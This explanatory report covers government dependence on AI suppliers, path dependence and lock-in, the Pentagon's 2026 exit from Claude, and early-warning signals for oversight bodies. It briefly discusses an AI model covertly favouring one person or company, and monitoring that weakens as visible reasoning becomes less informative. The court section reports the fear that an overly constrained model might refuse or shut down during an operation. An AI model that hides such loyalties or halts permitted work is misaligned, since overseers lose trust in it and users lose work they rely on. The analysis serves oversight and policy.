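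Researchers can look inside the model for signs that it treats one person or company as special when it decides what to do. These signs are hard to tell apart from ordinary knowledge, because a model will represent a famous builder differently from an obscure one even if it favors neither. Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer, and a loyal model's reasoning might show whom it was trying to help. But the UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026, in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, that this visible reasoning is becoming weaker evidence. Reasoning that shows no loyalty therefore shouldn't outweigh a pattern of favoring one person or company across thousands of answers.

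None of these methods would detect the process that Kulveit and colleagues describe, because people could become less necessary even if every model were even-handed. They suggest measuring society instead, for example by tracking AI's share of GDP separately from the shares of labour and capital, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI makes, and whether laws are becoming too complex for people to follow. They acknowledge that it is hard to say what a healthy level would be. Many of these measures would also rise if AI were simply useful, so researchers would also need evidence of whether people could still take the work back.

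## When does dependence become hard to undo?

People can usually take work back from an AI system soon after handing it over. Years later they may find that they can't, even if the system has not got any worse. Economists have studied how this happens with older technologies. In 2026 the Pentagon provided a large test of undoing dependence on AI when it removed Anthropic's Claude from its classified networks. The removal took about seven months, under favorable conditions that few other customers would have.

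### How a small lead can become permanent

*Path dependence* means that an outcome depends on the order of past events as well as on present conditions. Over half of the world's railway routes have rails 4 feet 8½ inches apart because the engineer George Stephenson had used that width on coal tramways near Newcastle. Puffert's *Path Dependence* explains that engineers have usually favoured a wider track. None of the original equipment is still running, but the width lasted because new trains had to fit the existing track and new track had to fit the existing trains.

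In *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, Arthur (1989) showed how one product's lead over another can become permanent even if every user chooses sensibly. In his basic model, two products, A and B, compete for users who arrive one at a time in random order. Half naturally prefer A and half prefer B. Each product also becomes more valuable as more people use it, perhaps because its makers improve it or help is easier to find. New users therefore weigh their own preference against the number of people who have already chosen each product.

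*Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns* gives the condition under which someone who prefers B will choose A anyway:

A's lead in users > (preference for B) / (value of each extra user)

If the preference for B is worth 10 and each extra user is worth 0.5, A's lead must exceed 10 / 0.5 = 20 users before people who prefer B will choose A. Users who prefer A would choose it anyway, so past that point every new user chooses A and the lead can only grow. B would win in the same way if it got more than 20 users ahead.

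If A's fans have an equally strong preference, each product starts with a 50% chance of winning, and the contest takes about 440 users on average to settle. But if the first ten users happen to be A's fans, A's chance rises to about 74%, even though neither product has changed. A supplier could gain the same advantage deliberately by persuading the first ten offices to choose its product.

Users in Arthur's model choose once and never reconsider, but a ministry can reconsider at every renewal. The benefit of extra users may also run out. Arthur (1983) notes in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, an earlier version of the model, that two products can share a market if the gains from wider use level off. That seems plausible for AI assistants across a whole country. A small lead may matter more inside one ministry, where colleagues share instructions and templates. In a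 housing ministry with 3,000 staff, a lead of 20 users could come from a single corridor.

### Removing the cause may not reverse the effect

A system shows *hysteresis* when it does not return to its old state after the cause of the change is gone. Arthur's model produces this easily. Suppose A's supplier offers a temporary discount worth 12 to each user.

| A's lead in users | A's advantage to someone who prefers B | The same, with the discount |
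| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | −10 | +2 |
| 10 | −5 | +7 |
| 20 | 0 | +12 |
| 40 | +10 | +22 |
| 60 | +20 | +32 |

With the discount of 12 on A, even people who prefer B choose A from the start. After 60 of these choices, A's supplier ends the discount. A is still ahead by 20 for someone who prefers B, so new users keep choosing A. B's supplier could not reverse this lead by offering the same discount of 12. It would need a discount worth more than 20 to win back people who prefer B, and more than 40 to attract everyone.

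It is difficult for a government to keep a second supplier alive once one is well ahead. Arthur pointed out in a 1983 paper that a small subsidy to the loser has no effect, while a large one may drive out the winner. Acting before the lead becomes decisive is cheaper, but at that stage it is hard to know whether there will be a problem.

The 1983 paper also describes a type of lock-in that it presents as the most common in practice. People adopt a technology because it suits their circumstances, and the circumstances change after everyone has adapted to it. The housing ministry's position is closer to this than to a race between two products. The ministry made a reasonable decision to buy its assistant for drafting letters, and then organised its casework around the assistant.

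### Was the winner just a good product?

The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis think the famous stories of lock-in are mostly wrong. The best known, popularized by Paul David, concerns the QWERTY keyboard. David argued that typing schools happened to teach touch typing on QWERTY first. Offices then bought the machines typists knew, and typists learned the machines offices owned, so a supposedly better layout called Dvorak never caught on. In *The Fable of the Keys* (1990), Liebowitz and Margolis found virtually no evidence that QWERTY was worse. Studies they cite put Dvorak's advantage at 2% to 6% at most, which may not justify retraining anyone.

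In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, Liebowitz and Margolis accept that early choices persist and that people sometimes regret them. However, they doubt that people often stay with a product when switching would leave them better off overall, because someone can usually profit by organising the switch. The owner of a better product could sell it below cost until enough users had joined. Procurement lawyers worry about the same pricing when an AI company offers its assistant to a government for $1, since a low opening price can create a supplier's hold on a market as well as break one.

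Puffert replies that people who choose early often cannot know which product will turn out better, so nobody can organise the switch in time. He also thinks path dependence matters for who wins, even when users do equally well either way.

Liebowitz and Margolis are right that popularity is poor evidence of lock-in. If the housing ministry renews its contract every year, the simplest explanation is that the assistant is good. But they ask whether users ended up with the wrong product, and a supplier can have influence even if they didn't. A ministry could be unable to leave the best assistant on the market, and a change to that assistant's default settings would still change housing policy. Their evidence also comes mainly from private markets, and they acknowledge in *Path Dependence* (Margolis and Liebowitz, 1998) that less is known about other settings. A company that keeps bad software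 may lose customers to competitors, but people who need housing support can't apply to another ministry.

### What can make leaving impracticable

In government, leaving may be hard partly because of the number of other users, but five other obstacles could each turn a difficult switch into lock-in.

| Obstacle | How it could arise in the housing ministry | What it would take to remove it |
| --- | --- | --- |
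| No alternative supplier | Rivals stop developing housing tools because the same company always wins | A large order, and time for a rival to build and certify a product |
| Lost skills | The officials who could assess a case unaided retire | Years of practice, with few people left to teach |
| Lost records | The reasons for past decisions exist only in the assistant's stored conversations | Nothing may be enough if the supplier has deleted them |
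| Law written around the product | A regulation requires a risk score that only this assistant produces | A new regulation |
| Dependents who defend it | Caseworkers, landlords and contractors have built their own work on it | A replacement they will accept, or the political will to overrule them |

Some of these obstacles last much longer than others. Money can bring back a rival supplier, and a government can often change a regulation within months if it wants to. But cancelling the contract does not bring back the retired caseworkers or the missing files, so lost skills and records are the clearest sources of dependence that outlasts the contract.

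Organisations also lose working knowledge that nobody would list as an asset. David (1994), in *Why Are Institutions the ‘Carriers of History’?*, compares an organisation's information channels and codes to long-lasting machinery. Officials need to know whom to ask, what a heading in a file means and which cases to refer upwards. If they have learned this through the assistant, the ministry could work badly for a while after switching the assistant off, even if it kept every employee and document.

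The defenders may be protecting their own interests rather than acting for the supplier. A landlord who has connected his accounts to the ministry's system will oppose a change because it would cost him money. He may lobby for the product more effectively than the company could, but a lobbying register would list him, if at all, only as a landlord.

### The dispute over Claude

American intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude since 2024, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In July 2025, the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* describes Claude as the first large language model on the Pentagon's classified networks and, until early 2026, the only one publicly known to be there.

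Throughout this period, Anthropic's terms for military users prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon did not treat these restrictions as a security risk. Its counterintelligence agency vetted the company for 18 months and then gave it a Top Secret facility clearance while the restrictions were in force.

The disagreement began in autumn 2025, when the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a new platform for the department. The Pentagon wanted permission for all lawful uses. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but not those two. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI allows forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. The Pentagon held that a supplier should have no veto over how the military uses its tools. Both positions became public in January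 and February 2026.

The court found that Anthropic's restrictions were purely contractual, and that once the military had installed the model, the company could neither access it nor directly see how the military used it. Anthropic therefore could not have enforced its terms by switching the model off, and its influence over military operations depended on whether officials honoured the contract. Anthropic had stated its condition openly, so this was not influence without demands. But the military's reliance on one model had grown quietly for more than a year, during which neither side had a reason to test that reliance.

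Officials gave conflicting signals about how much they needed Claude. Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) quoted one official in mid-February who conceded that Claude would be hard to replace quickly, because the other companies were "just behind" in specialised government uses. Nine days later, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic that the department had many other vendors, and gave the company until 27 February to allow all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and shut it out of government work, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. The threat to compel supply implies that the department could not easily do without Claude.

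Anthropic refused, and on 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, writing that the government did not need it. In early March, the Pentagon formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, with six months to phase Claude out. *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as ‘supply chain risk’* (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026) called the designation unprecedented and reported that it could force other government contractors to stop using Claude too.

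### Six months, eighteen months or seven?

A source close to Palantir, the defence contractor that hosted Claude on the military's secure networks, told Scientific American that swapping one model for another was simple. Changing everything people had built around the model was harder. Each connection to other software needed separate attention, and any replacement had to pass security reviews before it could run on a classified system. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official now at Georgetown University, also expected users' habits to cause trouble. They had learned where Claude tended to go wrong, so they might keep checking for those mistakes while its successor made different ones.

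The people doing the work expected replacing Claude at the Pentagon to take a long time. Capacity's *Replacing Claude could take 18 months, Pentagon users warn* (2026) attributed the 18-month figure to users inside the department. Fine Day Radio's *Military resists Pentagon order to drop popular AI tool despite security concerns*, a rewrite of a Reuters report, attributes a range of 12 to 18 months to Joe Saunders, the head of a government contractor, who was talking about certification. The estimate may therefore have come from fewer people than Capacity's headline suggests. In Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026), the Pentagon's chief AI officer said it would take more than a month just to start replacing the Anthropic products then in use in operations in Iran.

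According to Air Force Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026), staff and contractors considered Claude better than the alternatives. Some users were slow to give it up, and others were preparing to go back to it once the dispute was over. There is no sign that Anthropic organised this, but users' reluctance to lose a tool they liked worked in its favour.

In June, three months into the phase-out, the Pentagon was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements (Tech Times, *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude*, 2026). The six-month phase-out period ended in early September. On 10 September, Emil Michael, the under secretary who had led the negotiations with Anthropic, told reporters that about 90% of the work had moved and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*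 (Vincent, 2026) also quotes him as saying that all the work on Maven, Palantir's military intelligence and targeting system, had moved "months ago".

In early October, the Pentagon said that its use of Claude had ended. But sources told the BBC that Claude was still in the Maven system only a week before, well after the date that Michael's account implies. Both accounts could be partly right if Michael meant that rival models had become the standard choice in Maven while some teams still had Claude. Alternatively, Michael or the BBC's sources may have been misinformed. A log of the last request sent to Claude from each system would settle the matter, and an oversight body should ask for that log before it accepts any claim that an exit is complete. An estimate that 90% of the work has moved is much less useful, because the last 10% may be the hardest to replace.

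Counting from the president's order, the exit took a little over seven months. The deadline was about a month too short, and the estimates of 12 to 18 months were too long by about five months or more. Perhaps users exaggerated because they wanted to keep Claude. Or they may have been right about the normal procedures, which a department under orders from the president could speed up. Either way, a ministry can't learn its exit time by asking the people who like the product or the politicians who want it gone.

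### A court could not easily reverse it

The government had designated Anthropic under two laws, and the company challenged each designation in a different court. On 27 August, the US District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that the measures before it were unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's criticism of the government. The judge noted that officials had backed away from their earlier claim that the company had backdoor access to its deployed models. She also accepted that the Pentagon was free to choose any AI vendor.

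The appeals court in Washington ruled the other way on the other designation. In April, it refused to suspend the measure while the case continued, citing an active military conflict. On 25 September, it upheld the designation by two votes to one. The majority took seriously the possibility that an overly constrained model might shut down unexpectedly and cause an important operation to fail, according to Federal Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed as ongoing in November.

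By the time of the September ruling, at least nine-tenths of the work had moved away from Claude. If Anthropic had won, the ban would have ended, but the Pentagon would still have had new contracts, newly certified models and staff who had learned to use them, so hysteresis would have worked against the supplier. Some users who in March had planned to return to Claude may have had little reason to do so by October.

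### More suppliers, but no less AI

The Pentagon's exit from Claude shows that a very large organisation can leave an AI supplier it had relied on completely, so heavy use alone does not amount to lock-in. But the conditions were favourable. OpenAI announced a deal to put its models on the classified networks within hours of the designation. Its ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok were already in use on the military's unclassified systems. Anthropic had repeatedly offered to help with the move, and the Pentagon required it to keep supplying Claude for up to six months during the transition. The department also had plenty of money and a direct order from the president.

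The military had also used Claude for only about two years, and Kahn described it as closer to a chatbot on top of existing software than an agent that acts by itself. Most analysts who had done the same work without AI in 2023 were still around. Of the five obstacles in the table, the Pentagon faced mainly one, users who defended the product, plus a brief shortage of certified rivals. An exit after ten years, with agents running whole procedures and few people who remembered the old ones, would be very different.

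Michael has since said that relying on one model was a mistake regardless of the dispute, because that model might have fallen behind its rivals. He is right, but the department acted on this only after a quarrel. It had the information all along, since its own officials decided which models to approve for classified work, but nothing had prompted it to ask what would happen if the only approved model became unavailable.

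It is hard to tell how much replacing Claude affected performance. Michael said that military users of Maven liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found Grok much faster than either. But he had strong reason to present the move as a success, and the models had all improved since March. Another official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home could replace four hours on government systems. The official also complained that the military's platform did not let people build agents or connect AI to their email, so that comparison is not a fair test of the models either. The Pentagon could have measured the difference by testing Claude and its replacements on the same past cases before removing Claude.

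Overall reliance on AI did not fall. One official at the same conference had told staff not to bring work to the office unless they had run it through AI at least once. Each supplier now has less power over the department because others can replace it, but the department's need for AI in general has probably grown. Nobody has tested how well the department would function without any of these models. If the models share a bias, switching between them would not remove it.

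Changing suppliers did not settle the original argument. OpenAI at first accepted the Pentagon's demand for flexibility, but after protests from the public and its own staff, it added restrictions on surveillance much like the ones Anthropic had wanted. AI companies' employees and customers can evidently influence the terms on which a military gets AI, and switching companies does not remove that influence.

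### When someone else ends the access

The Pentagon chose to leave and set its own timetable, but other customers have had to leave because a supplier, or the supplier's government, cut them off.

In June 2026, the US Department of Commerce told Anthropic that it needed licences to provide its two most advanced models to any foreign person, including foreigners living in the United States. According to Woodward and Rogoyski's *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), Anthropic had no quick way to tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched both models off worldwide. Companies and public bodies in allied countries suddenly lost access and had no remedy under their contracts.

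Nobody demanded anything of those customers, and some of them may never have bought anything directly from Anthropic. The American government still had influence over their work, because a decision in Washington changed what they could do the next day. A review of their suppliers would have identified a company but missed the government that could tell it what to do.

The notice a customer gets before losing a system matters as much as the time it needs to replace it. A customer that needs seven months to move and gets six months' notice has to manage without the system for one month, or persuade the supplier to continue service a little longer. With no notice, the gap is seven months. The June order covered only two models, so many customers could presumably fall back on an older model or a rival's. A ministry that had tuned its procedures to one of the withdrawn models would have found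 it harder to switch.

In May 2025, the Associated Press reported that the International Criminal Court's chief prosecutor, Karim Khan, had lost access to his Microsoft email after the United States imposed sanctions on him. Microsoft said it had not stopped providing services to the court itself. Later that year, the German newspaper Handelsblatt reported that the court would replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, an open-source alternative. The loss of one email account was small and the court's work continued, but it apparently changed how the court judged the risk of relying on Microsoft. Like the Pentagon, the court looked for an alternative after a dispute, not because anyone had measured its dependence.

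Woodward and Rogoyski think most countries can't solve the problem by training their own leading models, because two countries control about 90% of the computing power used to develop and run such systems. They recommend combining negotiated guarantees of access, shared regional capacity and *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and run on their own machines, beyond the supplier's control.

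How much users would lose by falling back on an open-weight model depends on the task. In July 2026, the British and American governments' AI testing institutes tried the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3 on a simulated corporate network attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. It completed 17 of the 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. It finished the whole attack once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models finished six or seven times. That difference is serious for defenders who need to find weaknesses before an attacker does, but it might hardly matter for drafting letters about housing support.

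Open-weight models can serve as a backup if a main supplier disappears, but politics may be a harder problem than performance. Chinese companies now lead in open-weight models, and Woodward and Rogoyski warn that this backup is more politically exposed than people commonly assume. A ministry could keep a Chinese model on its own machines and then find, when it needed the model, that its government had banned it.

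## Which signals come before lock-in, and which only show adoption?

Lock-in makes a technology harder to give up, but governments mostly collect figures on adoption, meaning how much it is used. A ministry will probably have more users each year, spend more and report higher satisfaction whether it is simply pleased with its AI assistant or is losing the ability to work without one. More accurate figures of this kind wouldn't help to tell the two cases apart.

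Rising use doesn't show that the results are good. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026) adapts Arthur's model of competing technologies so that the quality of work depends on how many people use AI. Quality may improve at first, then fall as mistakes spread and people get worse at spotting them. Adoption continues because AI still saves each person effort, even as the results get worse for everyone. This prediction comes from a model, not data, but a ministry could check it by grading a sample of finished cases each year.

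A right to cancel the contract is also weak evidence that an organisation is not locked in. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that an organisation may keep the legal authority and physical access to switch a system off, yet find doing so increasingly difficult because it has no workable alternative.

A useful signal therefore has to relate use to another measure, such as exit time. Suppose two housing ministries both go from 2,000 AI-assisted cases a month to 6,000 over two years. Exit time rises from 6 weeks to 8 in the first ministry and from 6 weeks to 40 in the second. Their usage charts are identical, so only the exit times show that the second ministry has a problem and the first does not.

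### Ten possible signals

Nobody has tested any of the signals below on a set of cases of dependence whose outcomes are known. "Proposal" means the signal rests on reasoning alone. "Model" means it also follows from a mathematical model. "Partly tested" means researchers have measured the change, but not whether lock-in follows.

| Signal and source | Normal adoption | Before lock-in | Timing | Likely false positives | Evidence |
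| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exit time compared with use (purchasing) | Grows slowly or falls | Grows faster than use | Leads | A new security rule that slows every change of supplier | Proposal |
| Serious bidders per contract (purchasing) | Steady or rising | Fewer at each tender | Leads | Mergers, a badly written tender | Proposal |
| Exit drills (purchasing) | Improve with practice | Get worse, or managers cancel them | Leads | First drills, which usually go badly | Proposal |
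| Staff who can do the task unaided (staff tests) | Fewer, but only for skills nobody needs | Fewer for skills that catch mistakes | Leads | Staff turnover, harder test cases | Partly tested |
| Override rate compared with accuracy (usage records) | Falls as accuracy rises | Falls while accuracy is flat | Leads | Easier cases, heavier workloads | Proposal |
| The buyer's own checks on the supplier (audits) | Fall only as errors fall | Fall while the paperwork stays complete | Leads | More efficient checking | Model |
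| Rival models' scores on the office's tasks (model tests) | Close to the current model's | Low unless someone rewrites the instructions | Leads | Unusual tasks | Proposal |
| Rules that name one product's features (legislation) | Rules describe the result required | Rules require something only one product has | Usually late | Drafters who copied the only example they knew | Proposal |
| Users who lobby for their supplier (lobbying) | Ask for good tools from anyone | Oppose any change of supplier | Usually late | A product that really is better | Anecdotes |
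| Critics who fall silent (surveys, complaints) | Complaints fall as faults do | Complaints fall while faults remain | Unclear | Loss of interest in the subject | Proposal |

The number of bidders is probably the easiest early signal to track, because many governments already record it. When it falls, a ministry should also ask companies that read the tender why they did not bid. The fall means the ministry is losing its alternatives if they thought the current supplier was certain to win, but it means little if they thought the contract was too small.

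Testing rival models can help show whether staff keep using an assistant because it is better or out of habit. The ministry would give a rival's model a hundred past cases, first with the instructions staff wrote for the current assistant and then with new ones. If the rival does badly both times, the current assistant may simply be better. If it does badly with the old instructions but well with the new ones, the gap was a switching cost, which the ministry can estimate in hours of rewriting. Burnat and Davidson suggest related measures, such as how many tools work with only one provider and whether instructions can move from one model to another.

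Their model also predicts that documentation will be useless as a signal. The supplier always provides exactly what purchasing rules require, because providing more would cost money and expose it to penalties. The documents therefore look the same even when high switching costs have weakened the buyer's monitoring. Burnat and Davidson present this as a hypothesis. An auditor could test it by comparing the number of problems that buyers found on their own with the number that independent tests found.

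A drop in complaints is the hardest signal to interpret. People may have stopped minding the faults, as Emerson described, or the company may have fixed them. To distinguish the two, the ministry could keep a list of known faults and track the share that staff report. If that share fell from 60% to 20% over two years, product fixes don't explain the drop.

In early 2026, several of these signals would have suggested that the Pentagon was locked in to Claude. The Pentagon did depend heavily on Claude but replaced it in about seven months. A drill beforehand might have shown that it could switch.

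### Why exit time can grow faster than use

People may lose skills faster than they hand over work. Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, describe this with the equation

rate of change of H = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

H is people's skill, from 0 to 1, and D is the share of the work they delegate to AI. The first term is learning, which depends on the work people still do themselves, and the second is forgetting, which depends on the work they have delegated. α and β are the rates of learning and forgetting, and ε is a small number that allows some relearning even when almost no skill is left.

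If D stays fixed and we ignore ε, skill settles at

H = 1 − (β/α) × D/(1 − D)

Suppose β is half of α. Delegating a third of the work leaves skill at 0.75, delegating half leaves it at 0.5, and delegating 60% leaves it at 0.25. Delegating two-thirds leaves no skill. So raising delegation from 50% to 60% reduces skill by as much as delegating the first third did. A manager who watched only the usage figures would see a small, steady increase.

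The evidence for forgetting is stronger than the evidence for this curve. Park and colleagues cite one study in which students who had used GPT-4 without restrictions scored 17% lower on unaided exams than a comparison group. The colonoscopy study that Chalkidis and Søgaard reviewed found that after 12 weeks of using AI, doctors detected 21% fewer precancerous growths without it. Each study gives the model only one number for the speed of forgetting, and almost any curve would fit a single number. Park and colleagues also fitted the model to school mathematics scores in 15 countries, using internet adoption as a proxy for delegation, but many other things could have lowered those scores.

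Their simulations predict a sudden collapse in skill once AI reaches about 85% of expert ability, a threshold they call a hypothesis. By their benchmark measure, GPT-4 had already reached it in March 2023, so an oversight body could look for the collapse now in offices that adopted AI early.

The simulations also suggest that doing some of the work without AI would limit the loss of skill. When people did 20% of tasks unaided, their skill settled at about 0.31 instead of 0.16. Park and colleagues describe this as 92% more, but it is still less than a third of full skill. To reach 0.53, people had to do 40% of tasks unaided, which would be difficult for a busy ministry. A real ministry might do better than the model, because it can hire a skilled person from elsewhere to teach the others.

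### Slower recovery as a warning

Some systems change gradually until they reach a *tipping point*, where a small further push moves them into a very different state. A lake may stay clear for years while pollution builds up, then turn green and stay green. In *Early-warning signals for critical transitions* (2009), Scheffer, Bascompte and colleagues argued that many such systems recover more slowly from small disturbances as the tipping point approaches. Scientists call this *critical slowing down*, and they can measure it without knowing exactly how the system works.

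A simple version of the mathematics is

next deviation = a × current deviation + new random shock

The deviation is how far the system is from its normal level, and a is the share of that deviation that carries over from one period to the next. A disturbance halves after ln(0.5)/ln(a) periods.

| | a = 0.5 | a = 0.9 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Time for a disturbance to halve | 1 period | 6.6 periods |
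| Share left after five periods | 3% | 59% |
| Variance, if each shock has a variance of 1 | 1.3 | 5.3 |

Suppose an outage of the housing ministry's assistant leaves 1,000 extra cases waiting. After five weeks, about 31 of them are still waiting if the weekly carry-over is 0.5, and about 590 if it is 0.9.

The same change also makes each week's backlog more like the previous week's, which statisticians measure as *autocorrelation*. The backlog varies more too, because the effects of old shocks remain when new ones arrive. Its variance equals the variance of one shock divided by (1 − a²), so it roughly quadruples when a goes from 0.5 to 0.9.

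The most direct test is to disturb the system slightly and time its recovery. Scheffer and colleagues note that the disturbance can be small enough to pose no risk of tipping the system over. A ministry could switch its assistant off for one afternoon every quarter and measure how long the backlog takes to clear. If the backlog takes longer to clear each time, although staffing and caseload have not changed, the ministry is becoming less able to cope.

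But lock-in may not work like a lake. In Arthur's basic model, the lead drifts at random until one product is far enough ahead to lock in, so the lead has no normal level to return to. Its carry-over is 1 from the first day, so recovery can't slow down before lock-in. The theory fits the loss of skill better, at least if Park and colleagues are right that skill has two stable states, one in which people keep practising and one in which they have stopped.

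### Where these warnings failed

The warnings have worked in at least one large experiment. *Early Warnings of Regime Shifts* (2011) describes how researchers gradually added predatory fish to a lake over three years and compared it with an untouched lake next to it. Warning signs appeared more than a year before the food web had finished changing.

Early warning signals did much worse on ordinary monitoring records. O'Brien, Deb and colleagues (2023), in *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data*, tested many versions on plankton records from nine lakes, with 44 series that led up to an abrupt shift of the right kind and 242 that did not. Most indicators did no better than chance. A machine-learning model detected about 90% of the shifts, but it correctly classified only 20% of the other series in monthly data and 6% in yearly data. When the researchers rescaled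 the data, the same model became good at classifying the other series but missed most of the shifts.

Even without noisy data, the theory itself can give the wrong answer. *Early warning signals* (Boettiger, Ross and Hastings, 2013) collects examples. In one model of a population hunted by predators, the variance falls before the population collapses. In another, recovery slows although the population declines smoothly and no tipping point exists. A sudden external shock can also cause an abrupt change without warning. If a supplier's government cut off a ministry's access overnight, the ministry's earlier data might contain no sign of it.

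*Systematically false positives in early warning signal analysis* (Jäger and Füllsack, 2019) identifies classes of systems that always produce early warning signals but never tip, so more data would not correct these false positives.

The published record looks more encouraging. Dakos, Boulton and colleagues (2024), in *Tipping point detection and early warnings in climate, ecological, and human systems*, reviewed about 20 years of real-world applications and found that most early warnings performed well in most case studies. However, O'Brien and colleagues point out that earlier tests concentrated almost entirely on systems that had tipped, and such tests can't measure false alarms. *No evidence of critical slowing down in two endangered Hawaiian honeycreepers* adds that researchers in simulations and laboratories assess the warnings after they know the outcome, while the manager of an endangered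 species has to act before. An oversight body would also have to act before it knew the outcome.

### Too few elections

Chung, Chew and Lai (2016), in *Critical Transitions in Public Opinion*, looked for slowing down in American politics. They argued that the Republican Party lost support in California and 17 other states around 1992 and did not regain it even when its candidates became more popular elsewhere. They reported the expected warning in presidential approval ratings in 1991, but no such warning in the three later periods they examined.

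One correct warning and three cases where the method correctly gave no warning are too few to judge it. Even with a true false-alarm rate of 63%, the method would have a 5% chance of giving no false alarms in three cases. The researchers also knew what had happened in 1992 when they looked at 1991. Their broader election model suggested that the Republicans could lose in 2016 if President Obama's approval rating stayed at about 52%. The rating held up and the Republicans won, though this counts against the election model more than against the warning.

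In simulations that ran for a million rounds, *Regime change in a model for political opinion dynamics* (2026) found that opinion fragments well before a new view becomes dominant. Real elections provide much less data. The United States has held about 60 presidential elections, and *Entrenched time delays versus accelerating opinion dynamics* (2017), which models instability in democracies, acknowledges that confirming or refuting its approach would take far more data.

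Purchasing data are even thinner, since a ministry may renew its main AI contract only once every three years. Quarterly figures would give 20 observations in five years. A rough 95% margin of error for the carry-over is

1.96 × √((1 − a²)/n)

With 20 observations, the estimate could fall between 0.12 and 0.88 if the true value is 0.5, and from about 0.71 upwards if it is 0.9. These ranges overlap, so the ministry could miss even an increase from 0.5 to 0.9. Weekly figures would give 260 observations and shrink the margins to about 0.11 either side of 0.5 and 0.05 either side of 0.9.

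Even with frequent measurements, detection depends on measurement error and natural variability, as *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series* explains, and political data have plenty of both. Elections, budgets and reorganisations come at irregular intervals and change what is normal. If a ministry merges with another in the third year, its five years of data no longer form a single series. These methods are therefore best reserved for operational records such as backlogs, error rates and response times, which offices produce the same way every day.

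### How often would an alarm be right?

Suppose an oversight body watches 1,000 dependences on AI suppliers, and 20 of them (2%) will end in lock-in. A signal flags 80% of those 20 and 10% of the other 980. That makes 16 correct alarms and 98 false ones, so 14% of the alarms are correct. Most of the alarms are false, even though the signal is fairly accurate, because harmless dependences are so much more common.

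A second signal can help, depending on how the body combines the two.

| When the body raises an alarm | Real cases caught, out of 20 | False alarms, out of 980 | Share of alarms that are right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One signal appears | 16 | 98 | 14% |
| Two independent signals both appear | 13 | 10 | 57% |
| Either of two independent signals appears | 19 | 186 | 9% |
| Two related signals both appear | 14 | 49 | 23% |

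Requiring two independent signals raises the share of flagged cases that are real to about 57%, but misses 7 real cases instead of 4. Requiring a third would raise the share to 91% but miss almost half of the real cases.

The last row is probably closest to reality. It assumes that once the first signal has been set off, a harmless dependence has a 50% chance of setting off the second, instead of 10%, and a harmful one has a 90% chance, instead of 80%. An excellent product could easily set off three signals in the table of signals just by being good. Rivals stop bidding because they expect to lose, staff stop overriding the assistant because it is usually right, and users praise it to others.

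An oversight body should combine signals that go wrong for different reasons. A good product can reduce the number of bidders, but it doesn't explain why a team can no longer do the work unaided. Combining signals also makes them harder to manipulate. Scheffer and colleagues note that in financial markets, a pattern that predicts prices soon disappears because people profit from it. An AI supplier that knew the body counted bidders could encourage a weak rival to bid, but faking a successful exit drill would be much harder.

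The lake study shows that a model can have a high catch rate even when its alarms are barely more accurate than random picks. With 44 shifting series and 242 others, about 17% of the machine-learning model's alarms in monthly data would be right, compared with 15% for series picked at random.

The 2% in this example is an assumption, and nobody knows the real figure. If it were 20%, the single signal would be right 67% of the time. The body can get closer to that figure by choosing which systems to watch. An assistant that decides housing applications, in an office whose experienced caseworkers are about to retire, deserves attention before one that corrects spelling.

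An alarm that is correct 14% of the time can still be worth acting on if the response costs little. Boettiger and colleagues point out that the best balance between missed cases and false alarms depends on how much harm each does. At 14%, a response that always works is worthwhile if the loss it would prevent is more than about seven times its cost. A two-week drill could easily meet that standard, but cancelling the contract probably would not.

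### Indispensable technologies, with and without political control

Societies have come to depend on many technologies without giving the supplier control over politics.

| Technology | Could users replace the supplier? | Could the supplier interfere while service continued? | Political control |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard railway gauge | Nobody owned it | No | None |
| Pocket calculators | Yes, easily | No | None |
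| Electricity | Often not the local network | Hardly | Mostly limited to energy policy |
| GPS satellite navigation | Not for many years | Yes | Possible, with limited use so far |
| British telegraph cables | Not in wartime | Yes | Yes, in wartime |
| Southern Pacific Railroad in California | Not where it was the only route | Yes, through its prices | Yes, for decades |

A long exit time doesn't by itself mean that anyone has power over users. Replacing a railway gauge would take decades, but nobody can withdraw it or quietly change it. Losing a skill doesn't necessarily give a supplier power either. Many people can no longer do long division, but dozens of companies make calculators, and anyone can check one calculator's answers on another.

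In the cases that did lead to control, an identifiable owner could act against users who had no alternative. Before the First World War, British companies owned more than half of the world's undersea telegraph cables. Britain cut Germany's own cables when the war began, which pushed German messages onto routes that British intelligence could read. One of those messages was the Zimmermann telegram of 1917, which proposed an alliance with Mexico and helped bring the United States into the war. Britain made no demands of the people who used its cables. The Southern Pacific railroad, by contrast, combined its control over freight with open lobbying and came to dominate the commission that regulated it, until Californians elected a reforming governor in 1910.

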